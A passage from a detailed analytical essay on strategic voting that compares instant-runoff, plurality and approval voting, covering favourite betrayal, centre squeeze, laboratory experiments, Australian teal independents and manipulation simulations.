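Under plurality, the same shift strengthens the case for deserting Left. The chance of a first-place tie between Centre and Right falls by only about a quarter, whereas the chance of one involving Left almost disappears. Before the shift, a Left supporter needed to value the second choice above 0.69 to gain by switching. Afterwards, almost any preference between Centre and Right is enough. Each deserter gives Left's remaining supporters more reason to switch, until Left has lost most of its support.

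Under IRV, the incentive to compromise therefore weakens as more voters do so, which fits the survey finding that opportunities to compromise become rarer as others vote more strategically. This creates a problem that plurality does not have. If every Left supporter expects enough of the others to compromise, none of them will, and Centre will be eliminated. Voters who do not know what the others will do may easily misjudge whether to compromise.

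### Should supporters of minor candidates always betray?

Smith's website draws a much harsher conclusion. Its *Probabilities of "favorite-betrayal lesser-evil" (FBLE) situations in 3-candidate ranked-ballot elections* argues that people who like a third-party candidate best should rank the lesser evil first in every IRV election. The argument has three steps:

1. In 19.6 per cent of random three-candidate elections, the favourite's supporters could elect their second choice by ranking it first.
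2. If the attempt fails, the greater evil wins, as would have happened anyway. Betrayal is therefore free of cost for anyone who is convinced that the favourite cannot win.
3. Voters do not need to be convinced of this. It is enough that they think the favourite's chance of winning is well below 19.6 per cent, and third-party candidates win fewer than 1 per cent of American federal races.

Another page on the site, *IRV winner=loser failure*, claims that voters need to know only that "third party candidates rarely win". The Center for Election Science, an American organisation that promotes approval voting, likewise holds that such incentives make IRV degenerate into roughly plurality voting.

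Even with the 19.6 corrected to 12.2, the third step compares probabilities from two different settings. In the model's near-ties, each candidate wins a third of the elections, whereas the 1 per cent figure comes from real elections, where most third-party candidates have few votes. A candidate who rarely wins because few people vote for them will also rarely outlast the lesser evil, and ranking the lesser evil first can help only if that could happen.

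Eggers and Bouton (2024) give an example in which Rachel, a Republican, has 48 per cent, Dan, a Democrat, has 47 and Gus, a Green, has 5. Almost all of Gus's supporters prefer Dan to Rachel. If they all rank Gus first and Dan second, Gus is eliminated and Dan wins by 52 to 48. If they all rank Dan first, he wins with the same 52 per cent in the first round.

When a favourite is certain to be eliminated first, no tie can occur in which a sincere ballot and a betraying one would lead to different results, so the expected gain and loss from betrayal are both zero. Smith's second step is correct here, but it supports sincere voting just as well. Eggers and Bouton suggest that Gus's voters may be more satisfied with an election in which they could rank him first, and even a slight preference of that kind is enough to make sincere voting the better choice.

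Real elections give a fairer test than the ratio of 19.6 to 1. The three known American spoilers, Wright, Palin and Arab, all reached the final round, so the supporters who could have gained by betraying them were not the third-party voters Smith's argument is about.

The second step also fails in some elections. Betrayal can do harm even if the favourite has no prospect of winning, because a losing candidate can still keep a worse one out of the final round. Suppose that 100 voters have these preferences:

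| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Centre | either | either |
| 20 | Left | Right | Centre |
| 13 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 25 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 6 | Right | Left | Centre |

Right has 31 first preferences and drops out, and Centre beats Left by 61 to 39. If three of the 13 voters who rank Left, Centre, Right decide that Left cannot win and put Centre first, Left has 30 votes and drops out instead. Twenty of Left's ballots go to Right and ten to Centre, and Right wins by 51 to 49. The three voters were correct that Left could not beat Centre, but their switch elected their last choice instead of their second.

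This requires many Left supporters to rank Right above Centre, so it cannot happen when everybody's preferences fit on a line from left to right. The harm arises in less unusual conditions for voters who have this ranking themselves. In the *pivotprobs* example, the 10 per cent who rank Left, Right, Centre should always keep Left first. Putting Right first would add about 4 chances in 100,000 to Right's probability of winning, but it would also add nearly 3 to that of Centre, their last choice, and take more than 6 from Left's. Ranking Left first can help these voters even if Left loses, because Left may eliminate Centre and so let Right win.

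Part of Smith's case survives these objections. Smith's page also includes a model in which voters are somewhat more likely to rank the third-party candidate in the middle, which leaves that candidate with 30 per cent of first preferences against 35 for each of the others. In a large electorate, the candidate then has only a tiny chance of surviving the first round. A candidate who did survive would probably eliminate the voter's second choice and then lose. So in the rare case where the ballot matters, it is better to have ranked the second choice first. This is correct for voters with a compatible ranking, but the gain is as tiny as the chance it depends on, so it does not show that IRV punishes these voters for sincerity.

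Smith also argues that betrayal reinforces itself, because voters desert a third party that cannot win and their desertion keeps it from winning. This is true under plurality, but under IRV each voter who deserts makes the second choice safer and gives the others less reason to follow. People could still keep betraying out of habit or because someone has told them to, since it would do them little harm.

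Smith's evidence for the spiral is that two parties have historically dominated the countries listed as using IRV (Ireland, Australia, Malta and Fiji). However, Ireland and Malta elect their parliaments with the multi-winner version of the rule. The page also reports that third parties held no seats in Australia's House of Representatives, but this is out of date, since the Greens won four in 2022.

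The incentive to betray a favourite becomes serious once a third party has grown enough to compete. In *Instant Runoff Voting and Strategic Voting*, Bruenig imagines an election in which the Greens have 33 per cent of first preferences, the Democrats 32 and the Republicans 35. The Democrat is eliminated, those ballots split evenly, and the Republican beats the Green by 51 to 49. If 1 per cent of the electorate moves from Green to Democrat, the Green is eliminated instead and the Democrat wins by 65 to 35. Bruenig concludes that voters can safely support a weak favourite but have to abandon one who might win. Rob Richie of FairVote replied that this can happen but seldom does.

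Even in Bruenig's race, a Green voter does not always have to rank the Democrat first. The Democrat is almost certain to beat the Republican, and the Green has slightly less than an even chance of doing so. If the Greens and Democrats tie for last place, a Green voter gains by ranking the Democrat first only if the Democrat is worth at least about half as much to them as the Green, on a scale where the Republican is worth zero. A Green voter who sees little difference between the two larger parties is better off ranking the Green first, despite the risk that the Republican wins.

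## What voters and candidates do under instant-runoff voting

Eggers and Nowacki calculated how much voters could gain by voting strategically, but did not test whether people find the ballot that would benefit them most. Laboratory experiments can test this because researchers pay each subject according to who wins, so they know everyone's true ranking and can work out which ballot would have earned the most.

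### Laboratory elections

Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009) ran elections with 734 students in France and Canada for *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each subject had a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between that position and the winner's. Groups voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the result after each vote. Four groups of 21 used IRV.

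Under plurality, subjects learned to stop voting for favourites who had no realistic chance of winning. Sincere voting explained 69 per cent of votes in the first election of a series but 45 per cent in the last. There was no such trend under IRV. Blais and colleagues concluded that people vote sincerely under IRV because the strategic calculation is too hard for them.

The candidate at 10 would beat every rival head-to-head but lost all 16 IRV elections because of a centre squeeze. If everyone votes sincerely, this candidate gets three to five first preferences, and the others get at least four each. Once the two outermost candidates are eliminated, their ballots bring the moderates at 6 and 14 to at least eight votes each, and the centrist gains nothing.

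The subjects may have been less sincere than this conclusion suggests. Blais and colleagues checked every pair of candidates on every ballot and found that about nine in ten matched the subject's true preferences. But a ballot with five candidates contains ten pairs, so the average ballot had about one pair reversed. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, point out that this is consistent with people swapping their top two candidates.

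The set-up also gave few subjects a reason to compromise. In a final round between the two moderates, ten voters were closer to each moderate and the voter at 10 was equally close to both. Payments fell by one euro per step, so for everyone from 0 to 6 and from 14 to 20, an even chance of either moderate winning was worth the same as a certain win for the centrist. Unless subjects could foresee which moderate would win, only those at 7 and 13 could expect to gain by deserting their favourite for the centrist, and their average gain would have been one euro.

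Dellis and Kröger designed their experiment to give voters clear reasons to vote strategically in some elections and sincerely in others. Each of the 104 subjects voted alongside three computerised voters, after seeing those voters' ballots. The subject's true ranking was always A, B, C (and D when there were four candidates). Subjects earned $40 if A won, $30 if B won, $20 if C won and $10 if D won. They had to pass a test on how the count worked before voting.

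The table shows the three elections with three candidates. The average payoffs follow from the counting rules, with ties broken at random.

| Ballots of the three computerised voters | Payoff from a sincere ballot | Payoff from swapping A and B | Voted sincerely | Swapped A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA, CAB, CBA | $22.50 | $25.00 | 18.3% | 39.4% |
| BAC, CAB, CAB | $27.50 | $25.00 | 22.1% | 35.6% |
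| BAC, BAC, CAB | $32.50 | $30.00 | 25.0% | 56.7% |

Subjects swapped their top two choices about as often when the swap lost them $2.50 as when it gained them $2.50. They swapped even more often in the last row, perhaps because the swapped ballot was also closest to what the computerised voters had chosen.

Across the six IRV elections, 35.4 per cent of the ballots subjects cast were the best available. Subjects cast those same ballots 34.4 per cent of the time in elections where they were not the best, so most of the successes were probably luck. Subjects did not do significantly better when they tried each election a second time. Under the Borda count, where voters also rank the candidates but the result is easier to work out, 49.2 per cent of ballots were the best available.

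These results weaken a common defence of IRV, which Bouricius used about Burlington, that voters will be sincere because strategy is too complicated. Dellis and Kröger's subjects did find strategy too complicated, but only 20 per cent of their ballots were sincere, and 38.5 per cent put the second choice first. Dellis and Kröger note that this resembles the usual strategy under plurality, where supporters of a trailing candidate move to their second choice.

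The experiment probably overstates how often real voters do this. The candidates were colours, so subjects had no loyalty to a favourite. With only four voters, one ballot often decided the election, so subjects had good reason to look for a more effective vote than a sincere one.

Liu (2024), in *Vote to Give*, studied this outside the laboratory, in five weekly contests in which people voted on which charity should receive $500. Liu randomly assigned voters to plurality, IRV, or a ranked ballot on which only first choices counted. In contests between politically opposed charities, IRV voters were 11 percentage points more likely than plurality voters to return for a later contest. Voters whose ranked ballots counted only first choices were no more likely to return than plurality voters, so being able to rank candidates does not explain the increase. Liu attributes it mainly to a stronger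 sense that one's vote could matter, because the increase was concentrated among people whose second choice had won.

### Labor supporters and the teal independents

Australia offers the best evidence on real voters, because it has used IRV for its House of Representatives for over a century and requires voters to rank every candidate. Its main parties are the centre-left Labor Party and the centre-right Coalition of the Liberal and National parties. In 2022, independents known as "teals", who combined green and Liberal policies, defeated six sitting Liberals. Many of their votes seem to have come from people who preferred another party.

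An example with 100 voters shows why Labor supporters might put an independent first. The Liberal has 44 first preferences, Labor 29 and the independent 27. Ten of the independent's supporters prefer the Liberal to Labor, but only three of Labor's supporters prefer the Liberal to the independent. The independent drops out, and the Liberal beats Labor by 54 to 46. But if two Labor supporters who rank the independent second put the independent first, Labor drops out instead, and the independent beats the Liberal by 53 to 47.

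This is compromise as defined earlier, since these voters move their second choice to the top so that it wins. If most Liberal supporters also prefer the independent to Labor, the independent is the Condorcet winner and Labor is the spoiler, as Palin was in Alaska. David Solomon points out in *What Labor’s review reveals about tactical voting and the Teals* (Pearls and Irritations) that ranking the independent second would not be enough.

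In the Australian Election Study's survey after the 2022 federal election, 31 per cent of teal voters remembered voting Labor in 2019, 24 per cent Greens and only 18 per cent Coalition. Cameron, McAllister and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The 2022 Australian Federal Election* that most teal voters voted tactically to unseat the Liberal incumbent.

The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, because someone who voted Labor in 2019 could have sincerely preferred the independent in 2022. The survey also included few teal voters. Their average position on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) was 4.4, almost the same as Labor voters' 4.3, but this fits either explanation.

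The same team was more cautious in *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* (Cameron, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), suggesting that "perhaps up to a third" of independents' voters were voting tactically. Independents received about 7.3 per cent of first preferences nationally, so a third of their voters would be roughly 2.4 per cent of all voters. Of the people who voted for an independent in 2025, 38 per cent had voted Labor in 2022, 12 per cent Greens and 8 per cent Coalition. Another 38 per cent had already voted for an independent or minor party.

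Solomon describes evidence of tactical voting from Labor's own review of the 2025 election. Australians elect senators on the same day by a multi-winner ranked system, so Labor supporters who vote for someone else in the House can still vote for Labor in the Senate. In 14 seats with close contests involving teals or other independents, Labor's share of the House vote was between about 11 and 22 percentage points lower than its share of the Senate vote, with an average gap of just over 16 points. Labor usually does 2.5 to 5 points better in the House than in the Senate, so Solomon puts tactical voting in these seats in the high teens.

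This is better read as an upper limit, because the local independent was not on the Senate ballot. People who sincerely preferred that independent to Labor, and Labor to the other parties standing for the Senate, would have added to the gap without betraying a favourite. The two sources are still fairly consistent. If an independent won 36 per cent of first preferences in one of these seats, and a third of those came from tactical voters, tactical voters would make up 12 per cent of the seat's voters.

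Compromise on this scale could easily decide a seat. If 12 per cent of the electorate switched from Labor to an independent, the independent's lead over Labor would grow by 24 points, because each switch takes one vote from Labor and gives one to the independent. An independent who led Labor by less than this would have trailed on first preferences if everyone had voted sincerely.

Voters in these seats only need to know from past results that Labor cannot win locally and that the independent might, without doing the calculation that Dellis and Kröger's subjects failed at. Swapping the top two candidates on the ballot is a good rule in such seats, though a poor one to follow everywhere. Well-funded campaigns and heavy media coverage made these seats easier to identify.

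Compromise is rarely useful where Labor and the Greens compete for second place. *Does tactical voting happen in Australia?*, on the Australian election blog The Tally Room, explains that most supporters of each party strongly prefer the other to the Liberals. If one party would beat the Liberal in the final round, the other almost certainly would too, so voters can rank their favourite first. In 2025, nearly 90 per cent of Greens voters ranked Labor above the Coalition, according to *Election flows reveal nearly 90% of Greens preferenced Labor ahead of Coalition* in Pearls and Irritations.

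A teal candidate has an advantage over Labor that the Greens lack, because some Liberal supporters will rank a teal first but would never rank Labor above their own party. Even so, Labor supporters may not always need to compromise by ranking the teal first. The Tally Room found that nine seats held by independents had all previously been Liberal, still had a Liberal runner-up and had been moving left. Once such a seat has moved far enough for Labor to beat the Liberal too, Labor supporters can return to their party without risking a Liberal win.

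### Withdrawals, pacts and how-to-vote cards

Candidates can prevent a spoiler effect by withdrawing. In Alaska's 2024 US House race, the Republican Nancy Dahlstrom came third in the open primary, behind Peltola and Begich, and then withdrew. Begich beat Peltola in November.

Under IRV, the last-placed of three candidates is never a spoiler if voters rank everyone, so Begich should not have needed Dahlstrom to withdraw if the candidates were going to finish in the same order as in the primary. But Alaskans do not have to rank everyone, and in August 2022 a fifth of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else. A party that fears losing votes this way has a reason to run only one candidate, even though IRV is supposed to make that unnecessary.

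Candidates who stay in the race can ask their supporters to rank an ally second. *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) cites a news report about two candidates for a Harlem council seat who asked voters to rank them both to push out a third. Zohran Mamdani won New York's Democratic mayoral primary in June 2025 after forming a coalition with another progressive, Brad Lander, according to Good Good Good's *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*.

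Pacts like these do not require anyone to betray a favourite. They reduce the number of exhausted ballots, which helps whichever ally stays in the count longer, but they do not prevent a centre squeeze. If Palin and Begich had made such a pact in August 2022, the extra transfers might have elected Palin, but the pact could not have saved Begich, who was eliminated before any Palin ballot could move to him.

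Australian parties hand out how-to-vote cards at polling places, which suggest a complete ranking of the candidates. Blais and colleagues note that such recommendations spare voters from working out a strategy themselves. However, Cameron and colleagues found that the share of voters who followed a card fell from 56 per cent in 1996 to 31 per cent in 2022. To organise compromise voting through the cards, a party would have to rank a rival first. Solomon notes that Labor's review does not discuss whether local branches encouraged supporters to vote tactically.

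Candidates may also change their platforms. *Politics Transformed?* (Buisseret and Prato, 2022) models how candidates choose between mobilising core supporters and appealing to undecided voters. In the model, IRV makes platforms more polarised when voters are not very engaged or have strong party loyalties, or when one candidate has many more core supporters than another.

Parties that dislike the results of IRV can try to abolish it. Santucci (2021), in *Variants of Ranked‐Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective*, describes how leaders of both parties in Pierce County, Washington, organised its repeal a year after an independent won a nonpartisan race there.

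### Does betrayal keep two parties dominant?

Critics such as Smith argue that favourite betrayal reinforces itself under IRV and so keeps two parties dominant. Their evidence includes Australia, where Labor and the Coalition have dominated the House for generations.

Blais and colleagues start from the work of the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, who in the 1950s distinguished two ways in which electoral systems hold back small parties. The mechanical effect is that small parties win few seats for their votes. The psychological effect is that voters expect this and abandon them. Favourite betrayal is part of the psychological effect, so if the critics are right about Australia, few voters there should give small parties their first preferences.

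About a third of Australian voters give their first preference to a candidate outside Labor and the Coalition. According to Parliament of Australia figures, the combined first-preference share of Labor and the Coalition was 68 per cent in 2022, the lowest since the Liberal Party's creation in 1944, and it fell to 66 per cent in 2025. The table compares the 2025 vote, from Wikiwand's *2025 Australian House of Representatives election*, with the seats listed in the Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election*.

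| | First preferences for the House | House seats | Senate seats up for election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 34.6% | 94 | 16 |
| Coalition | 31.8% | 43 | 13 |
| Greens | 12.2% | 1 | 6 |
| Independents and others | 21.4% | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 100% | 150 | 40 |

The two main parties won 91 per cent of the House seats but 72.5 per cent of the Senate seats, even though the same people voted for both chambers on the same day with ranked ballots. The main difference between the two elections is that each House seat has one winner, while each state elects six senators at a time.

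A party with 12 per cent of the vote in every district will win almost no single-member seats under plurality, IRV or most other rules, even if nobody betrays a favourite. A party or group with the same share concentrated in a few places will usually win more. Independents won 10 House seats in 2025 with 7.3 per cent of first preferences, while the Greens won one with 12.2 per cent. These results fit the mechanical explanation better than the critics' explanation.

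The comparison between the chambers is imperfect because minor parties campaign harder for the Senate and some people vote differently there. Australians may also abandon small parties more than first preferences suggest. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, a study of two-round runoffs by Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, found that voters united behind a few candidates about as much as under plurality, even when they had no strategic need to. If IRV voters do the same, small parties would win more first preferences under fully sincere voting than they do now.

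But the clearest Australian cases of favourite betrayal have worked against the two main parties. Labor supporters deserted their party to help independents beat the other main party, and the number of House members outside both parties rose from 6 in 2019 to 16 in 2022. Such voting was not the only reason for the increase, but its effect was the opposite of the spiral that critics predict.

International comparisons do not settle the question either. Santucci points out that most democracies with ranked ballots adopted them to manage competition between several existing parties, whereas the United States had two-party politics before and after. The number of parties therefore affects the choice of voting rule, as well as being affected by it.

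The critics' stronger argument is the centre squeeze, which can keep a third party out of office even if every voter is sincere. Under a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, the British Liberals would probably have won most of the seats where IRV would have had a spoiler. IRV can therefore hold back a centrist third party in a way that single-member seats alone do not.

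## How approval voting compares

Approval voting rules out favourite betrayal because no voter can gain by withholding approval from a favourite. Whether it also rules out spoilers depends on how voters decide whom to approve. Choosing whom to approve also gives groups of voters many more opportunities to vote strategically than they have under IRV.

### Why approving a favourite never hurts

Under approval voting, a voter never gets a worse result by adding an approval for their favourite, F. If the rest of the ballot stays the same, F's total rises by one and no other total changes. If F then has the most approvals, the voter's favourite wins. If F joins a tie for first place, the voter gains some chance of that result. Otherwise, the result is unchanged. The same argument applies to any number of voters who share a favourite, so approval voting meets the sincere favourite criterion for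 such groups as well as for individuals.

Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, compare a voter's possible ballots and discard any ballot if another always does at least as well and sometimes better, however other people vote. They prove that under approval voting, the remaining ballots are those that approve all of the voter's top choices and none of their bottom choices. A voter who ranks Left, Centre and Right in that order therefore has only two sensible ballots, Left alone or Left with Centre. Under plurality, this voter's best ballot can be a vote for Centre alone.

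With four candidates, a voter may do best under approval voting by leaving out a candidate they like better than one they approve, though never by leaving out their favourite. Such a ballot is called insincere. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, and everyone else belongs to one of two camps, one approving a and b and the other approving c and d. The voter doesn't know which camp is larger. Approving a and c makes a beat b by one vote if the first camp is larger, and makes c beat d by one vote if the second is. This ballot is insincere because it includes c but not b.

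### Whether to approve a second candidate

The hard choice under approval voting is where to stop. Suppose a voter values Left at 1, Centre at u and Right at 0, and has already approved Left. An extra approval for Centre matters only if Centre is level with, or one vote behind, the leading rival. If that rival is Right, the approval helps Centre to win instead of the voter's last choice, which is worth u. If the rival is Left, it helps Centre to beat the voter's favourite, which costs 1 − u. Ignoring three-way ties, the voter should approve Centre when

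P(Centre and Right tie for first) × u > P(Centre and Left tie for first) × (1 − u).

If the two ties are equally likely, the voter should approve Centre when u is above 0.5. If a tie with Right is nine times as likely as a tie with Left, the threshold falls to 0.1.

In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023), simulated voters follow a simpler rule. They approve every candidate they value more than the expected value of the result. Suppose a voter values Left at 1, Centre at 0.6 and Right at 0, and gives Right a 60 per cent chance of winning, Centre 30 and Left 10. The expected value is 0.28, so the voter approves Left and Centre. If the chances of Left and Right are reversed, the expected value is 0.78 and the voter approves only Left.

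Voters therefore need polls to use approval voting well, as they do under plurality. A mistake about which other candidates to approve can make their favourite lose or let their last choice win, but approving their favourite never gives them a worse result.

### The 100-voter election under approval voting

The table shows who wins the 100-voter election when different voters approve their second choice as well as their first.

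| Who approves a second choice | Left | Centre | Right | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35 | 26 | 39 | Right |
| All 35 Left voters | 35 | 61 | 39 | Centre |
| The 14 Centre voters who rank Left second | 49 | 26 | 39 | Left |
| Everyone | 49 | 100 | 51 | Centre |

If all the Left voters also approve Centre, Centre wins with 61, but fourteen of them are enough, since that takes Centre to 40. It also takes fourteen under plurality and only five under IRV, but under both rules those voters have to put Centre ahead of Left.

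Once all the Left voters approve Centre, no group of voters can get a result it prefers by changing its votes. Only 39 voters prefer Right to Centre, and they already approve Right alone. If the 35 who prefer Left to Centre stopped approving Centre, Right would win.

In the third row, Left wins although it would lose head-to-head to both rivals, which cannot happen under IRV. Right's supporters could prevent this if 24 of them approved Centre. Brams and Sanver (2005) show in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* that the outcomes approval voting can produce from any one set of preferences include the winners under IRV, Condorcet methods and rules that award points for rank. Critics can fairly call approval voting indeterminate for this reason. Defenders of approval voting can reply that a ranking doesn't show whether a voter finds the second choice nearly as good as the first or nearly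 as bad as the last, and that an approval ballot gives some indication.

Brams and Fishburn's main example is the 1970 Senate race in New York. James Buckley, a conservative, won under plurality with 39 per cent, against 37 for Richard Ottinger and 24 for Charles Goodell, both more liberal. They think a majority almost certainly preferred either of the other two to Buckley. They cite an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting with about 59 per cent, against about 55 for each of the others. Under IRV, Goodell would have been eliminated first, and Ottinger would probably have won the final round. If the estimate is right, approval voting would have elected the candidate acceptable to both other camps, while IRV would have decided between the two with more first preferences.

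### Does approval voting have spoilers?

Voters' approvals of the other candidates may or may not change when one candidate withdraws, and the answer depends on which we assume.

Approval voting has no spoilers if voters' approvals stay fixed. Each candidate's total depends only on how many voters approve that candidate, so removing a loser leaves the other totals and the winner unchanged. Green-Armytage relies on this reasoning in a study of how often losing candidates can change a result by entering or leaving a race. In the study's summary, Green-Armytage rates approval voting's vulnerability as "minimal", but did not simulate the method. The rating assumes that voters judge every potential candidate, whether or not that candidate stands.

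The assumption that approvals stay fixed can be implausible, though. Suppose everyone in the 100-voter election approves one candidate, so Right wins, and Left then withdraws. With fixed approvals, the 35 Left voters would approve neither remaining candidate, and Right would beat Centre 39 to 26. But all 35 prefer Centre to Right, and if they approve Centre in the two-way race, Centre wins 61 to 39, so Left was a spoiler in practice.

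Advocates of approval voting can answer that approval is an absolute judgement, in which a voter decides whether a candidate would be acceptable in office regardless of who else is standing. Some voters may well think like this. If the 35 Left voters do, they judge both Centre and Right unacceptable, and their abstention from the contest between those two reflects that judgement.

This defence is hard to combine with the usual advice on how to vote. By Brams and Fishburn's own test, a voter who prefers one of two candidates should never abstain, because a vote for the better one can only help. The voters in Wolk and colleagues' simulations also decide whom to approve based on who is running. Green-Armytage's sincere voters do the same in the separate part of that study on strategic voting, where they approve any candidate of above-average value to them. For example, a Left supporter might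 value Left at 1, Centre at 0.4 and Right at 0. The average is 0.47, so this voter approves only Left. If Left does not run, the average is 0.2 and the voter approves Centre.

Anyone who uses this defence to deny that Left is a spoiler must also accept that Right should win a two-way race against a candidate whom 61 of 100 voters prefer. If preferences stay fixed instead of approvals, a three-candidate election has a spoiler in the same case as under IRV and plurality, when the winner would lose head-to-head to another candidate.

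The dispute disappears in the special case where every voter sorts the candidates into two groups, good and bad, and is indifferent within each group, because voters then have nothing to adjust when a candidate leaves. Brams and Fishburn prove that in this case approval voting always elects a candidate who loses to nobody head-to-head, and that it is the only unranked single-round rule that does. The case excludes Left voters who like Left much better than Centre or Right but still see a real difference between those two.

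*Ranked Choice Voting And the Center Squeeze in the Alaska 2022 Special* (2023) converted the ranked ballots from Alaska's August 2022 election into approval ballots under a range of assumptions. Peltola would probably still have won, but the result depends on how many voters would have approved a second candidate. If she had won, Palin would in practice have been a spoiler under approval voting too, because Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head.

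If Palin's supporters had been the only voters to approve a second candidate, Begich would have needed approvals from 21,990 of them to win. The same number would have had to switch to him under plurality, and far fewer under IRV, but with approval voting they could still have supported Palin.

The requirement is lower if other voters also approve two candidates. If the same share of each candidate's supporters who ranked a second choice had also approved that choice, Begich would have won with a share above 35 per cent, or about 1.25 approvals per ballot. But in a polarised race, Peltola's supporters might have been less willing to approve a Republican than to rank one second, because approving one could have made Peltola lose.

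### The Burr dilemma

Voters' reluctance to approve a second candidate is the main weakness of approval voting. Under IRV, ranking a second candidate cannot hurt the first, a property called later-no-harm. Under approval voting, approving a second candidate can help that candidate overtake the favourite. Wolk and colleagues describe later-no-harm and protection against favourite betrayal as desirable but conflicting, and say that nobody has yet proposed a non-random voting rule that provides both when there are more than two candidates.

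Nagel (2007), in *The Burr dilemma in approval voting*, argues that approval voting's failure to satisfy later-no-harm can undo its advantages when two candidates appeal to the same voters. The name comes from the American presidential election of 1800. Each elector cast two equal votes, a system Nagel regards as a variant of approval voting. Thomas Jefferson's party meant Aaron Burr to become vice-president, but all its electors voted for both men, who tied with 73 votes each. The House of Representatives then took 36 ballots to choose Jefferson.

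If one elector had left Burr off his ballot, Jefferson would have won outright. But each candidate's allies had a reason to withhold votes from the other, and if too many had done so, their opponent John Adams could have won. Nagel attributes the tie more to this strategic problem than to a coordination error.

The same thing can happen with ordinary voters. Suppose 100 people vote on candidates A, B and C, and A and B are similar. Of these voters, 32 rank the candidates A, B, C and 28 rank them B, A, C. The other 40 approve only C.

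| | B's supporters approve both | B's supporters approve only B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters approve both** | A and B tie with 60 | B wins with 60 |
| **A's supporters approve only A** | A wins with 60 | C wins with 40 |

Each side does best when it approves only its own favourite and the other side approves both favourites. If both sides approve only their own, the candidate they like least wins. Game theorists call this a game of Chicken. Nagel warns that ambitious candidates and disciplined blocs could set off a spiral of retaliation that reduces approval voting to plurality.

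IRV avoids this problem here because nobody gains by leaving out a second choice. It eliminates B, all 28 ballots move to A, and A beats C by 60 to 40. Nagel therefore suggests IRV or the Coombs rule as a sturdier reform. If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, C wins with 40 votes, which is also the worst result under approval voting.

However, C wins only if at least 21 people on each side approve only their favourite, because A needs nine approvals from B's 28 supporters to pass C, and B needs thirteen from A's 32. The incentive to withhold approval also weakens as more voters do so. When A and B are far ahead, a tie between them is much more likely than a tie with C, and most voters should approve only their favourite. As approvals fall and C catches up, ties with C become more likely and approving both A and B becomes worthwhile again. Voters can adjust like this only if polls show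 them what is happening, and they may still misjudge it.

*"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system*, a page on Smith's website, accepts that the problem is real but disputes its name, because Jefferson and Burr finished ahead of everyone else in 1800. The problem arises when two similar candidates appear to be the front-runners. *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?* (Brams, 1988), by contrast, stresses that centrist voters can approve more than one moderate and so keep out an extremist who would win under plurality.

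A formal model supports part of each position. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) studies a majority that wants to defeat a common opponent but is divided between two candidates. The majority is divided partly because voters have different information about which candidate is better, and partly because some have opposite preferences. Approval voting lets the majority coordinate and choose the better candidate, which plurality and two-round elections do not always do. This result holds as long as not too many voters have opposite preferences. Nagel's problem is most serious when loyal supporters of A and B make up nearly the whole majority, as in the example with 32 and 28 voters.

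FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* makes a related objection, that approval voting is unfair because informed voters will always gain a significant advantage over others. In the table, A's supporters do win by withholding approval from B if B's supporters approve A in good faith. But the tactic doesn't always work, since C wins if both sides use it. Informed voters can also gain at others' expense under IRV, as in the push-over election, but the opportunities are much rarer.

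### Studies that compare all three rules

The best-known comparisons measure vulnerability to coalitional manipulation, and approval voting does badly. The table gives the share of simulated elections that some group of voters could manipulate.

| Source of preferences | Candidates | Approval | IRV | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American survey | 3 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 28.9% |
| American survey | 6 | 88.2% | 22.1% | 69.6% |
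| German survey | 3 | 28.1% | 2.0% | 22.5% |
| Voters spread along one dimension | 3 | 54.9% | 17.1% | 28.2% |
| Voters spread over four dimensions | 3 | 47.2% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

Most of the figures come from Green-Armytage. The American data are from the American National Election Studies between 1968 and 2008, whose respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage treated every possible set of politicians from a given year as an election. The last two rows use 99 voters and candidates whose positions follow bell curves.

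The German row comes from Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*. They built 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 surveys taken between 1977 and 2008. Both studies assume that sincere voters approve every candidate whose value to them is average or better.

The two surveys give very different figures for approval voting. One reason may be that Green-Armytage counted only respondents who rated no two candidates equally, whereas the German elections include voters with tied ratings. By Brams and Fishburn's theorem, a voter who is indifferent between two of three candidates has only one sensible approval ballot, so an electorate with many such voters has less room for strategic voting.

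IRV's lead in resisting manipulation is smaller when voters' positions lie on a line, where centre squeezes are common. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which compared 22 rules, similarly found that IRV and its variants generally resisted manipulation best, but that this did not seem to hold in the kind of electorate that a one-dimensional model produces. Even so, IRV still has a clear advantage over approval voting in Green-Armytage's one-dimensional results.

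Durand's 2026 comparison covers only rules that use rankings, so it leaves out approval voting. Earlier simulations with the same American election ballots and Netflix ratings included it. Groups could manipulate approval voting in more than 59 per cent of the American cases and more than 93 per cent of the Netflix ones, against about 4 per cent for IRV in both. The simulations converted the data into approvals only roughly, counting Netflix users as approving every film they gave at least three stars out of five, and American voters as approving every candidate they ranked average or better. Different cut-offs would give different rates.

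### Why approval voting can rate worse and still protect favourites

Under plurality, and under IRV with three candidates, a group of voters can manipulate the result only by abandoning their favourite. Under approval voting, they can try to do so while still approving their favourite, either by also approving a compromise candidate or by withdrawing approval from a rival.

Green-Armytage's results separate the two. In the American survey data with three candidates, voters could gain by raising a compromise candidate in 21.9 per cent of elections under approval voting, 2.0 per cent under IRV and 29.1 per cent under plurality. They could gain by lowering a rival in 49.5 per cent under approval voting and never under the other two. (Some elections are open to both strategies, so the approval figures overlap.)

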